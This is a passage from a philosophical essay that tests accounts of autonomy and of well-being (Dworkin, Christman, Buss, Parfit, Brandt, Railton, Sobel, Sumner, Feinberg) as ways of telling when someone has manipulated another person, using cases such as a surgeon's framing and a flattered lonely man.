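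Under Mele's own condition, a person's values aren't her own if someone gave them to her by bypassing her capacities for controlling her mental life, she can't now shed them, and she didn't arrange the bypassing herself. This covers Beth's case but not most everyday manipulation, which works through those capacities, as when the husband argues with his wife about her friends.

### A definition that fits either answer

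Dworkin's requirement looks like just what a test for manipulation needs. Combined with the idea that manipulators get people to act on wants that aren't theirs, it produces this set of definitions:

- Someone manipulates a person when he gets her to act on a want that isn't her own.
- A want is her own when she approves of it and her reflection is procedurally independent.
- Her reflection is procedurally independent when nobody has subverted it by hypnosis, subliminal messages, manipulation or similar means.

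The patient agreed to the operation after her surgeon told her that 90% of people survive, and on reflection she approves of her wish to have it. If we assume that the surgeon didn't manipulate her, then her reflection was independent and the wish is her own, which implies that the surgeon didn't manipulate her. If we assume that the surgeon did, then her reflection wasn't independent and the wish isn't her own, which implies that the surgeon manipulated her. The definitions don't contradict one another, but they fit both assumptions, so we would already have to know whether the surgeon manipulated her in order to apply them.

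Dworkin was defining autonomy, so he made no mistake in leaving others to explain what manipulation is. The circle appears only when they explain manipulation by appealing to autonomy, but this is hard to avoid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says more generally that it is very difficult to separate reasoning that gives us autonomy from reasoning that undermines it without tacitly relying on the idea of autonomy.

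There must have been a day before anyone had manipulated the patient. We can break the circle by starting there and counting only earlier manipulation against her reflection at any given time. But then nothing the surgeon does on Monday can count against her reflection on Monday. Someone who shapes both a want and the approval of it in a single conversation, as Iago sometimes does, would never count as manipulating anybody.

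### Listing the forbidden influences

A more direct solution is to replace the word "manipulation" with a list of specific acts. Suppose a hospital counts a patient's decision as her own if she approves of it on reflection and no one has lied to, threatened, hypnotised or drugged her. An inspector could apply this rule without circular reasoning.

The rule permits the surgeon's wording because framing isn't on the list. Someone has to decide whether the hospital should add it, and the list gives no basis for that decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls theories of autonomy incomplete if they merely stipulate that certain influences pervert a person's decisions, since they don't explain why those influences do so and others don't. It describes several principles that could provide the explanation.

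One proposal is that an influence undermines autonomy if it leaves a person's reasoning too insensitive to the reasons that exist. This may well be the best of the proposals, but it again requires us to decide which reasons count, and the example of Nadia's boat, pension and debt showed how much depends on that decision.

Another principle, held by some philosophers, is that a person can't form her own point of view without self-respect and self-trust, so other people can undermine her autonomy by stopping her from developing them. This fits Irving when he makes Tonya doubt her own judgement. It doesn't fit Othello, who trusts his judgement far too much, or the saver whose broker showed her accurate but one-sided evidence. Illness can also destroy someone's self-trust without a manipulator.

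Incompatibilists think autonomy is impossible if causes outside our control determine our motives, so their answer requires no list. They hold that cases of mind control only draw attention to the lack of autonomy in every want with such causes. If they are right, the honest adviser's remarks about rents rule out autonomy just as the dean's psychologists do, provided the remarks determined what Tonya wanted. Incompatibilism may have merits as a theory of free will, but it doesn't help someone distinguish the adviser's influence from the psychologists'.

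### Asking the person how she came to want it

Christman's condition avoids both the circle and the list because it leaves the judgment to the person concerned, so nobody else needs a theory of which influences are bad. If Tonya finds out that her second friend wanted the job for himself and is disgusted that she listened to him, her wish to turn it down wasn't her own, but if the discovery doesn't bother her, it was.

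In Beth's case, the result can depend on when she is asked. She would have resisted the psychologists on the evening before they came, so the 1991 condition gives the right result if it refers to her at that time. The 2009 condition refers to Beth after she wakes up with Ann's values. She may be horrified that people meddled with her brain, but she may also think that they rescued her from a wasted life, since by her new values they did.

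The philosopher Paul Benson raised a more realistic objection in 1991. He describes an eighteen-year-old student who does well academically and has many friends, yet feels bad about herself because she doesn't have the right look, and spends a great deal of time and money on her hair and body. Her standards of beauty go so deep that, according to Benson, it isn't plausible that she would have resisted acquiring them even if she had been aware of the process. Her desire is therefore authentic under the 1991 condition, which many feminist philosophers find hard to accept.

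People whom nobody has manipulated can also meet the condition. A man who has loved opera for thirty years might realise that he took it up to impress a snobbish aunt. He has a negative emotional reaction to his love of opera and enjoys it less for a while, but his aunt never tried to influence him. So alienation can't be enough for manipulation, though it may still be a reason to look more closely at what happened.

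Outcomes probably affect the answers as well. A patient who is healthy ten years after an operation will tend to forgive the surgeon's choice of words, while one who has been in pain ever since may feel cheated, even if both surgeons said the same thing with the same motive.

### Defending a choice one never made

Asking people about their wants assumes that they can recognise them. In 2005, the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues published an experiment that casts some doubt on this. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and sometimes asked why they had chosen it. In three of the fifteen rounds, he used a card trick to hand them the other photograph.

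Participants noticed the swap at the time in only about 13% of these rounds, or about a quarter when including those who claimed afterwards to have suspected something. Those who noticed nothing explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected, and some mentioned details that only this face had, such as earrings. The researchers call the effect choice blindness.

They later found it outside the laboratory. In a 2010 study, 180 supermarket shoppers tasted pairs of jams and smelled pairs of teas, and noticed no more than a third of the swaps. In a 2012 study, 160 people marked how far they agreed with moral statements, and a trick with the paper then reversed the meaning of two of them. When they discussed their answers, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement, and many argued for the opposite of what they had marked.

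A sincere and fluent defence of a choice is therefore weak evidence that the person made it, let alone that she made it for the reasons she gives. This is a problem for any test that relies on endorsement, because a customer who tells an investigator why she bought something may be composing the explanation on the spot.

However, the participants in these experiments had little at stake, so the results are weak evidence that Tonya could mistake a job she turned down for one she accepted. The experimenters also asked about choices and opinions, not about which desires the participants wanted to have. And the endorsements may have been true by the time people gave them, since the same researchers later found that participants came to prefer the faces they wrongly believed they had chosen. On Frankfurt's theory, such a preference might be their own.

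The results matter differently for Christman, whose condition concerns how a person would react to the way her want actually arose. Someone who has missed a swap is wrong about how her want arose, so an investigator has to learn the history from another source and show it to her before asking for her reaction. For example, the investigator could show Tonya her second friend's application for the same job, and then ask how she feels about having turned it down.

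### Autonomy that survives manipulation

Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that the connection between manipulation and autonomy is much weaker than people suppose. The first part of her argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, is that manipulators don't take away their targets' ability to choose and usually depend on it, as Iago depends on Othello to make up his own mind.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy provides independent support for this. It accepts that Othello fails to do what he has good reason to do when he kills Desdemona, but holds that he is still the author of his actions. It takes the same view of weakness of will. Someone who gives in to temptation against her better judgement still authorises what she does, though she governs herself less fully than a person with a stronger will. On this view, the parent who buys the phone acts on his own authority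 even if Noggle is right that he acts from weakness of will.

In Buss's own account, the threat to autonomy comes from afflictions such as pain, fear, anxiety, fatigue and depression that are intense enough to distort a person's reasoning. Nadia's uncle might undermine her autonomy in this way if the nightmares he gives her are bad enough, but a swindler who keeps his victims cheerful and well rested would not undermine theirs.

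The second part of Buss's argument is that it wouldn't be rational for autonomous people to refuse all manipulation, because much of it is benign and some is valuable. Her main example is romantic love, which often grows through behaviour that we could fairly call manipulation. A man who waits a day before answering a woman's message, so as not to seem too keen, is managing her feelings, and she may be doing the same to him.

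Defenders of the connection between manipulation and autonomy have replied that autonomy can include the ability to achieve the ends one has chosen. Othello doesn't want to kill an innocent woman, and Iago's lies make him worse at getting what he wants. This seems a reasonable way to use the word, but a misprinted railway timetable also makes people worse at getting what they want, and it doesn't manipulate them. An observer would also have to know what Othello wants, because the test is now whether he achieves his wants rather than whether they are his own.

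Another reply is that the manipulation involved in courtship isn't wrongful if autonomous people would consent to it. This may rescue the claim that manipulation is wrong when it undermines autonomy, but it doesn't help identify manipulation, because anyone who makes it grants that courtship involves manipulation that autonomous people could accept.

A similar defence is available for Irving. Perhaps he briefly undermines Tonya's autonomy when he manipulates her into staying away from her partner, but strengthens it overall. On Frankfurt's theory, it is hard to say what he undermines, since the desire she acts on is the one she endorses. On Dworkin's theory, he might have subverted her reflection, but only if his tactic was one of the forbidden kinds, and manipulation is the only one it obviously resembles.

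### Wants that no history could make one's own

Some philosophers avoid questions about history by arguing that certain wants can't be autonomous, however a person acquired them. Thomas Hill's example of the Deferential Wife shows why. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and moves to a new city for his career. He doesn't defer to her in return. She tends not to form interests of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. Andrea Westlund points out that the wife seems wholehearted about her role, so she counts as autonomous under Frankfurt's theory.

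On strong substantive accounts of autonomy, a preference for subservience can't be autonomous, whatever the person thinks of it. Natalie Stoljar defended a view of this kind in 2000. She started from what she calls the feminist intuition, that preferences shaped by oppressive norms of femininity are not autonomous, and argued that theories concerned only with how people reflect can't explain it. Her main examples are women who risked unwanted pregnancies partly because they accepted such norms, such as the norm that a respectable woman doesn't plan to have sex.

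Susan Wolf's account sets a standard for people's capacities rather than their preferences. Her example is JoJo, whose father, a sadistic tyrant, raises him to share his values. JoJo endorses those values completely, but Wolf holds that he isn't free, because his upbringing has destroyed his ability to tell right from wrong. Weaker substantive accounts require only that people have certain attitudes toward themselves, such as self-respect.

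None of these accounts is circular, since an observer can apply them without first identifying manipulation. But applying them doesn't identify manipulation either. The Deferential Wife may have absorbed her ideas from a whole society, with no particular person trying to influence her. Beth wakes up with values that no substantive account would rule out, since wanting to write philosophy is neither subservient nor immoral.

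The accounts also require observers to judge what is good for a person, which the appeal to autonomy was supposed to make unnecessary. Reath (1998), in *Autonomy, ethical*, describes the approach as treating values that fail some objective standard, for example by being clearly detrimental to individual fulfilment, as a sign that the person lacks autonomy. To apply that standard, an observer needs a view about what fulfils people.

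Westlund proposes a condition that doesn't require one. She argues that women can be authentically committed even to norms that subordinate them, provided they are prepared to answer to other people for the commitment. An observer could check whether the Deferential Wife meets this condition by asking her to defend her way of life. We would learn something about her if she were willing, but the participants in the choice-blindness experiments were also willing to answer for preferences they had never expressed.

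Several feminist philosophers dislike the strong accounts for reasons that resemble Sarah Skwire's complaint about economists. Marilyn Friedman allows that a woman who stays with an abusive husband may be acting on her deepest commitments, such as her religious view of marriage. She would count this woman as autonomous, though less so than someone who rejects such norms. Uma Narayan objects to treating women in restrictive communities as "compliant dupes of patriarchy". She describes the Sufi Pirzadi women of India, who live in relative seclusion at home and whose community expects them to veil in public. They say openly that these customs limit their education and freedom of movement, but they also value the modesty the veil expresses and the standing it gives them among other Muslim women. An observer who claims their wish to wear it isn't really theirs would have to think they have weighed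 those things wrongly.

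## Theories of what is good for a person

Anyone who thinks that a woman has weighed modesty wrongly against freedom of movement relies on a view of what is good for her. Philosophers call this welfare or well-being, meaning how well a person's life goes for that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes it from other kinds of value. For example, a gift to charity may be morally good, and good for the recipients, without being good for the giver.

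If we agreed on a theory of welfare, an interest-based test would be easy to state. Somebody has led a person away from her good if her life goes worse for her than it would have gone without his influence. To apply the test, we would still need to know what makes a life go well and how to find out how well a particular life is going. We could know either of these without knowing the other, just as people measured temperature long before they understood what heat was, and someone could understand heat without having a way to measure temperature.

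### Three families of theory

Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best*, sorts theories of welfare into three families:

- Hedonistic theories hold that the best life for someone is the happiest one, usually the one with the greatest balance of pleasure over pain.
- Desire-fulfilment theories hold that it is the life that best fulfils his desires.
- Objective list theories hold that certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them.

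Suppose a lonely man plans to spend his free evenings studying to become a surveyor. The secretary of a bowls club that needs members flatters him and lets him think she likes him more than she does. He joins, gives up studying, makes some friends and comes to enjoy his evenings there. Did the secretary lead him away from what is good for him?

A hedonist would compare the pleasure in the two lives. According to Jeremy Bentham, the value of a pleasure depends on how intense it is and how long it lasts. So an observer would have to estimate how much the man enjoys the club and how much he would have enjoyed studying and whatever followed. If the books would have bored him and surveying would have been no more pleasant than his present job, the secretary led him towards what was good for him.

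The observer can't just look for a feeling of pleasure, because there may be no single feeling that all pleasures share. Parfit points out that quenching a thirst, reading a tragedy and knowing that one's child is happy have no distinctive quality in common. He thinks they are alike in that people want these experiences while they are having them. On this view, which he calls preference-hedonism, the better of two experiences is the one the person prefers. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric, so preference-hedonism implies that thinking in torment was better for him. If the lonely man would rather struggle with a textbook than laugh in a clubhouse, the hedonist's verdict changes, and the textbook is better for him.

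Either way, hedonists don't count the secretary's pretence against her unless it affects how his life feels to him. Many philosophers think this is a mistake because of Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give people whatever experiences they most wanted while they floated unaware of the real world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they often dismiss hedonism too quickly on this basis. But even if hedonism were true, a hedonistic test for manipulation would awkwardly count clumsy manipulation, which hurts its targets when they discover it, as more harmful than skilful manipulation.

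### Counting desires

Desire theories can count a deception as a harm even if nobody discovers it. On the version Parfit calls the Success Theory, which considers only people's desires about their own lives, a man who strongly wants not to be deceived is worse off when someone deceives him, even if he never finds out. So if the lonely man has this desire, the secretary has done him some harm. To find out whether she harmed him overall, we have to weigh that desire against his others.

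The simplest method is to consider only what he wants at the time. When the secretary approaches him, he wants to study, so she leads him away from what is good for him. A year later he wants to go to the club, so a friend who persuaded him to go back to his books would be doing the same.

Most desire theorists look at a whole life instead. On what Parfit calls a summative theory, we give each fulfilled desire a positive number and each unfulfilled desire a negative one, according to its strength, and add them up. Suppose the man's desire to qualify has a strength of 50. On each of a hundred evenings after he joins the club, he also has a desire of strength 2 to be there, which he fulfils. If he still wishes he had qualified, joining gives a total of 100 × 2 − 50, or 150. If he had studied and qualified, he would have fulfilled that desire and never acquired the others, for a total of 50.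 On this theory, the secretary seems to have done him a great deal of good by giving him a hundred desires that he could easily fulfil.

Parfit rejects summative theories because of a similar case. He imagines injecting you with a drug that gives you no pleasure but makes you wake every morning with a very strong desire for another dose. You will always have enough of the drug to fulfil this desire. A summative theory implies that he has benefited you, which is hard to believe. He prefers global theories, which consider only a person's preferences about their life as a whole or a substantial part of it. You would prefer not to be an addict, so a global theory implies that he has not benefited you. If the lonely man would prefer, on the whole, to have become a surveyor, a global theory implies that the secretary led him away from what was good for him.

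Suppose, however, that after a year at the club he no longer cares about surveying. Parfit describes a choice between going to a party and staying at home to read *King Lear*, where he wouldn't regret either choice. If we judged each evening only by the preferences he would have after choosing it, each would be better than the other. Parfit suggests comparing how strong those preferences would be. If the lonely man doesn't regret joining the club and is mildly glad he did, but would have been very glad to be a surveyor, then surveying would have been better for him.

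To apply this, an observer has to know about desires that the man never had. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* holds that how good a life is for you depends on how you feel about it while you are leading it, not on how you would have felt about it if you had never led it. The man's present opinion of surveyors is then no guide to how good a surveyor's life would have been for him. The observer needs the opinion he would have had as a surveyor, and can't ask him for it because he never became one.

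### Items on a list

An objective list seems easier to use because an observer can check whether the lonely man's life contains the items on it, but the observer still has to decide how much each item is worth. Parfit's examples of things that might be good for people include knowledge, rational activity and the development of one's abilities, and many lists also include friendship. Studying would have given the man knowledge and a skill, while the club gives him friends.

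Richards (2024) provides some support for the club, suggesting that many people are very badly off without adequate social connections, whatever other goods they have, and that money, free time or better professional opportunities wouldn't solve the problem. A list theorist who agrees will probably say that the secretary did the man good, but one who thinks developing a difficult skill matters more than company at a bowls club will say the opposite. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Scanlon doubts that any theory will ever let us compare such goods, since so much depends on context.

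Parfit also mentions things that might be bad for people, such as being deceived and being manipulated. Manipulation is plausibly bad for its target in itself. But an observer can't use this item on the list to find out whether the secretary manipulated the man, because the observer would already need to know the answer to apply it.

Critics call objective lists elitist because they imply that something can be good for a person who neither wants nor enjoys it. Parfit ends by describing a combined theory, on which people benefit from having things like knowledge and mutual love while strongly wanting them. On this theory, the man would gain little from an evening studying a subject that no longer interests him, or from an evening enjoying the secretary's company if her affection is false. His friendships with the other members could do him good if they are real.

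None of this settles whether the secretary behaved well. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications, and someone with a very elitist view of what is good for people can consistently oppose all paternalism. The economist who thinks a woman would be better off buying a washing machine than renting one needn't think anyone should stop her from renting.

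### Brandt's test of desires

A person's actual desires are a poor guide to what is good for him when he doesn't know what his options are like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood. He could leave to become a cook or a gardener, but he has no idea what either life is like, so he chooses to stay. Staying may fulfill his strongest desire about his life as a whole even though another life would suit him better. Many philosophers have therefore turned to informed desires, which are those a person would have if he knew the relevant facts and reasoned well.

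Richard Brandt developed an influential version in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He tests a desire by asking what it would be if facts and logic had influenced it as much as they could. As Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, the test starts with an intrinsic desire, one that would persist even if the person put all thought of its consequences out of his mind. The person then confronts the desire with relevant information "by repeatedly representing it, in an ideally vivid way, and at an appropriate time". Brandt calls this process cognitive psychotherapy. A desire is rational if it would survive the process and irrational if it would disappear. Brandt proposes replacing talk of what is good with talk of what people rationally desire.

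In *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, Velleman (1988) says the information consists of what the science of the day accepts, facts that publicly accessible evidence supports, and the principles of logic. It also has to affect particular desires, so a fact depressing enough to take away a person's appetite for everything presumably wouldn't count against his desire to play bowls.

Brandt also bars anyone from influencing the person through their own prestige, evaluative language, rewards or punishments, or artificially induced feelings such as relaxation. Most of the tactics that Irving might use on Tonya would break one of these rules. So Brandt's test of desires includes a process test for influence, because it depends on what a person would want after being informed without pressure.

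Suppose the lonely man takes the test by repeatedly picturing the secretary counting subscriptions, his unopened textbooks, and the faces of the members who are pleased to see him. If he still wants to go to the club afterwards, his desire was rational, even though it began with flattery. Otherwise, it was irrational. A desire can therefore pass the test even if there was something wrong with how he came to have it.

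Brandt accepts that his definition counts a desire as rational if a person learned it so firmly in early childhood that no information can shift it. Sennett objects that a compulsive eater who fully understands the danger would then be eating rationally, and that an alcoholic who keeps drinking after losing his job, family and friends would be drinking rationally. This is a serious fault in a test of manipulation. A parent who frightens a small child into a lifelong horror of leaving home might produce a desire that passes Brandt's test, while a parent who did this less thoroughly would produce one that fails it.

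Sennett suggests a third category. Desires that information strengthens or creates would be rational, desires it weakens would be irrational, and desires it doesn't affect would be neither. The horror of leaving home would then no longer count as rational, but an observer couldn't use the test to judge whether staying at home was good for the child.

*Brandt's Instrumentalism* makes a deeper objection, that Brandt confuses conditioning with deliberation. Someone who pictures a hangover whenever he sees a bottle may stop wanting to drink because he has come to associate the two, not because he has concluded anything. If so, Brandt's test identifies psychologically healthy desires, which isn't the same as identifying rational ones. An advertiser who shows a car on an empty mountain road every night for a month also uses repetition and vividness. Brandt could reply that his test uses only true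 and relevant facts, whereas the advertisement is misleading because the car will mostly be driven in traffic. That is a good reply to this advertiser, but not to one who truthfully shows how comfortable the seats are.

### Railton's informed self

*Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) states Peter Railton's 1986 view as follows: something is good for me if and only if my fully informed self, contemplating my situation, would want me to want it. Railton didn't identify a person's good with what his informed self would want for itself, because someone who knew everything would have no use for a map or a doctor's opinion, though both may be good for someone who doesn't know the way or the diagnosis.

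Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and longs for a glass of milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. If he knew everything about his body and his circumstances, he would want his actual self to want clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for him. The same facts explain why drinking clear fluids would make him feel better.

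Part of the appeal of Railton's view is that the adviser is still Lonnie. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, is drawn to the idea that a person's good depends on something in himself, and asks why anyone should care about a good unconnected to his motivations. Noggle's *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes a similar intuition, that the aims by which we judge a person's life shouldn't be completely alien to his own. Railton's view seems to respect this intuition while allowing that a person can be wrong about what is good for him.

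What follows is less clear when the person doesn't yet have such a desire. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, says that eating pineapple might benefit him if he would love the taste, even though he has never tried it and doesn't want to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, a true desire theory requires that the person have the desire. If a theory implies that he would benefit from getting something he doesn't want, it is really an objective list theory that uses informed desires to find out what belongs on the list.

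The lonely man had no wish to join a club before he met the secretary. Suppose his informed self would have wanted him to want to join. On Sobel's view, she led him to something good for him that he didn't know enough to want. On the encyclopedia's view, the club could do him no good until he wanted to go there, and her flattery made him want to.

The disagreement is partly about whether informed desires make things good or only show us what is good. David Enoch argues that they can only show us what is good. It makes sense to put a new battery in a slow watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch reads. If the reading determined the time, a slow watch would be as good as any other. Similarly, Enoch thinks there is no reason to correct people's desires unless what is good for them is independent of what they desire.

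Sobel replies that the corrections do track something independent, namely what the options would be like. A woman may desperately want to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and would be miserable. In a sense she wants only the marriage she imagines, not the one she would have. Information shows which options she wants as they really are, and those options can still be good for her because she wants them.

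This seems a reasonable defence of the theory. An observer trying to detect manipulation needn't decide between Sobel and Enoch, though, because informed desires can be a useful guide to what is good for a person whether or not they determine it. The same may be true of coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that a powerful AI system should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better. *Against Utilitarianism*, a forum post about Sobel's work, quotes Enoch's argument and expresses doubt that it matters for the proposal. Both the observer and the AI system need people to have informed desires that someone can discover.

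### One adviser for many lives

*Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel 1994) argues that the whole approach is unworkable. To judge which life would be best for the monk, his informed self must know what it is like to be a monk, a cook and a gardener, and perhaps many other things. Reading about these lives isn't enough, because no description fully conveys what a life is like to somebody who has never lived one like it. But if he lives them all, the earlier lives will change how he experiences the later ones. A monk who remembers running a busy kitchen doesn't learn what the monastery is like for an orphan who has never seen anything else.

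Sobel's own example is a first kiss. After many kisses, a person can no longer experience one as if it were her first. She could if she forgot each life before starting the next and then remembered them all at once, but it isn't obvious why we should trust the preferences of someone who has just recovered from amnesia and is overwhelmed by memories of several hundred lives. According to Murphy (1999), Sobel thinks that the limitations that full information removes are fundamental to people's ability to value things as they do.

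Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, also doubts that we could evaluate our options if we had enough information about all of them at once. Norlin (1995), in a review of the article, explains why Rosati thinks choosing a life differs from choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream. Eating liquorice ice cream doesn't change what you like. But suppose someone can either become sympathetic and attentive to other people or make herself stubbornly blind to their feelings. She is choosing whether to develop or stifle certain sensibilities. Fully appreciating either life normally requires being a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would be so changeable that he would have no personality of his own on which to base a preference.

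Even if such an adviser could exist, Rosati thinks the adviser might be too different from the person to speak for her. Suppose a tactless woman tells her friends about all their faults. To understand how this affects them, her informed self must feel for them in a way that she can't. That self would want her to want to keep quiet about their faults. But if she has no empathy, it is unclear why that self's wishes should matter to her. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no clear reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of himself is obsessed with it.

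The lonely man's informed self has a similar problem. The actual man knows only the loneliness, while his informed self knows how it feels to be welcome somewhere after years of eating alone, and to master a difficult subject. If the informed self recommends the club, the advice may come from someone the club has already changed.

Norlin isn't convinced by either of Rosati's objections. He says she shows that an ideal adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible, and that whether people would care what their adviser wanted is an empirical question. He also points out that her objections apply only to full information. We could ask instead what a person would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing. Rosati herself refers to ordinary optimal conditions, in which someone is free of emotional distress and aware of the information available.

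Sobel's later view is also milder than his 1994 article might suggest. In 2009 he still thought the objection about first kisses was serious, but he considered informed desire accounts the most plausible theories of well-being available.

Requiring only limited information is much more practical for an observer, who can tell the lonely man what the secretary was up to and what surveyors earn, then ask him what he wants. But someone has to decide how much he needs to know. He may leave the club if he has to be told the secretary's motive, and stay otherwise. The choice of facts can therefore determine what counts as good for him, so a manipulator would want to make that choice.

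### Presenting the facts fairly

Full information would remove the need to select facts, but somebody would still have to choose how to present them. The surgeon's patient can work out the death rate from the survival rate, but the two wordings may still affect her differently, so knowing all the facts may not determine what she would want.

Brandt's method has the same difficulty, because the patient has to picture the facts repeatedly, in some order. Suppose her desire for the operation has a strength between 0 and 10. Picturing her recovery moves it halfway to 10, and picturing her death moves it halfway to 0. She alternates between the two until the pattern settles. If x is the strength of her desire just after she pictures her death, picturing recovery raises it to (x + 10)/2, and picturing death again halves this to (x + 10)/4. The pattern has settled when x = (x + 10)/4, which gives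 x = 10/3. Her desire then keeps alternating between 3⅓ after she pictures death and 6⅔ after she pictures recovery. If she agrees to the operation whenever her desire is above 5, her informed decision depends on which outcome she pictured last.

She could take the average, which is 5 and doesn't settle the question. Or she could picture the outcomes in proportion to their chances, with nine recoveries for every death, which gives an average of 9. That seems fairer for an operation with published results. But nobody has such figures for the lonely man, so it is unclear how often he should picture himself opening a letter that says he has qualified and how often he should picture himself eating alone.

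Sobel describes a fair way to find out which ice cream someone likes best. The tester cleans the person's palate between flavours, varies the order in case toothpaste affects the first taste, and doesn't know which answer to expect. The test is fair even though nobody has an independent view about which flavour the person ought to prefer, which shows that an idealising procedure needn't depend on its designer's opinions. The test works because each taste wears off, leaving the person unchanged when they try the next flavour. Rosati argued that lives aren't like this, so there may be no neutral order in which to try them.

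A defender could say that a person's informed desire is whatever she would want under every fair way of presenting the facts, and that if her preference depends on which fair presentation she gets, neither option is better for her. This is probably the most honest version of the theory, but it still relies on a distinction between fair and unfair presentations. Tonya's second friend told her only the truth but presented it unfairly, so drawing that distinction is part of what a test for manipulation was supposed to do.

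Railton's version also raises the question. Suppose Lonnie is stubborn, and his informed self knows that he will want clear fluids only if somebody lies to him about the milk. Would his informed self still want him to want them if that took a lie? Shemmer argues that an informed self can't want me to want what it would be irrational for me to want, and that we must specify how I could rationally acquire the desire. What my informed self could reasonably want me to want is therefore limited by what he could reliably convey to me. This keeps manipulation out of the theory only by requiring the informed self to communicate in a way that lets me acquire the desire rationally.

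### Happiness that is one's own

L. W. Sumner makes the same requirement explicit in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), which argues that welfare is authentic happiness. Happiness here is roughly a person's satisfaction with her life by her own standards, and it is authentic if it is both informed and autonomous. Sumner adds these conditions because people can be satisfied with very little when they don't know what is happening to them, or when others have trained them to expect nothing better.

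Sumner largely lets the person decide which information matters. A woman may have been happy for years with a partner who was deceiving her. When she finds out, she may decide that those years were worthless, or that they were good despite his lies. Sumner thinks her priorities determine how much the truth matters to her welfare. So an observer could tell the lonely man that the secretary only wanted his subscription, and ask whether he is still satisfied with his life. If he is, his happiness passes this part of the test.

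His happiness passes the other part of the test only if the standards by which he judges his life are his own. Sumner says they aren't if they result from such things as indoctrination or manipulation. A hostile observer could say that the secretary has taught the man to value company above achievement. Whether his happiness is authentic then depends on whether this was manipulation. Using Sumner's theory to find out whether she manipulated him would therefore be circular, which is the same problem we had with Dworkin's procedural independence.

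Sumner is giving a theory of welfare, not a test for manipulation, and he has good reasons to want the condition. He also suggests treating what people say about their own happiness as authoritative unless there is some reason to doubt it. That is sensible for a survey, where nobody has alleged manipulation. It is less useful for investigating the secretary, because the investigator is trying to find out whether there is reason to doubt the man's answer.

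### Interests that serve almost any aim

Observers can avoid much of this by considering only things that are useful whatever a person's good is. In *Harm to Others* (1984), the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg calls interests in these things welfare interests. They include staying alive for a while, physical health, freedom from severe pain, emotional stability, a minimal income, a tolerable environment, and the ability to take part in ordinary social life and keep friends. Feinberg contrasts them with more ultimate aims, such as writing a novel or raising a family, almost all of which are hard to pursue without a minimum of health and money.

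John Rawls had a similar idea in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). His primary goods are things that rational people want whatever else they want, and they include rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect. He used them to compare people's shares in a society whose members disagree about how to live. A hedonist, a desire theorist and an objective list theorist can all agree, for different reasons, that poverty and illness usually make a life worse. An observer doesn't need to know which of them is right to judge this.

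A list this short is enough to identify some of the most harmful manipulation. Iago destroys Othello's emotional stability within days, and Feinberg's list includes the absence of groundless anxieties and resentments. The same item covers a man who persuades his wife that she is losing her mind. A swindler who takes a pensioner's savings sets back her interest in a minimal income, and a cult that cuts its members off from everyone they know damages their ability to keep friends. The list also covers Jacques, whose cousin drove him to suicide, because his death is a harm even though the cousin's arguments were sound.

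A test based on Feinberg's list of welfare interests doesn't detect what happened to the lonely man. The secretary left him less isolated, as healthy as before and hardly poorer. If becoming a surveyor was what mattered most to him, she made him lose his main aim without harming any interest on the list. The politician who quotes Scripture without believing it also doesn't harm his voters' welfare interests, at least until he is in office.

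The two lists differ about money. Feinberg's welfare interests require only a minimum of money, so a broker who tricks a rich saver out of a sixth of a percentage point doesn't set any of them back. Rawls's primary goods have no such limit, so on his list the saver has lost some wealth, and Tonya, whose second friend kept quiet about the free housing, may have lost income and an opportunity. But an observer who treats more wealth as better will also conclude that Nadia's uncle did her a favour by frightening her into paying into her pension when she wanted a boat. Rawls allowed that some people might not want more of these goods, for religious reasons for example, and replied that nobody would force them to accept more. That reply works for people who are free to turn the wealth down, but not for Nadia, whose uncle has made her too frightened to spend the money as she wishes.

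The list also produces false positives. A friend might honestly persuade a banker to join a religious order that requires a vow of poverty, or to volunteer for a lifeboat crew. The banker ends up poorer or in more danger, but the friend hasn't manipulated him. A setback to one of these interests is therefore only a reason to investigate how the influence worked or what the influencer had in mind.

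Adding an item to the list could catch the remaining cases, but an observer would need a theory of manipulation to apply that item, which he does not need to read a bank statement or a medical record. Feinberg's list, for example, already includes a certain amount of freedom from interference, and one could say that this covers interference with a person's choices by flattery or one-sided information. The secretary would then have set back one of the lonely man's welfare interests, but an observer could not tell this without a theory of manipulation.

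## Influence that changes what a person wants

A year after the secretary flattered him into joining the bowls club, the lonely man no longer cares about becoming a surveyor. He wants to spend his evenings at the club, and does. When he joined, what she caused him to do differed from what he wanted, but her influence has since changed what he wants, so the two now match.

This is the hardest case for the gap view, because the influence has changed the wants that serve as its baseline. An observer can still find a gap by comparing what the man wants now with what he wanted before he met the secretary, or with what he would want now if she had left him alone. But neither comparison distinguishes her from an honest friend who talked him into playing bowls.

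### Wants that producers create

Economists were arguing about a version of this problem before philosophers took much interest in manipulation. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, Galbraith (1958) attacked the idea that rich countries must keep producing more because people want more. He argued that a want is urgent only if it originates with the person who has it. Advertisers and salesmen create wants for the benefit of the firms that make the goods. People also come to want what they see their neighbours buying, so production creates wants even without advertising.

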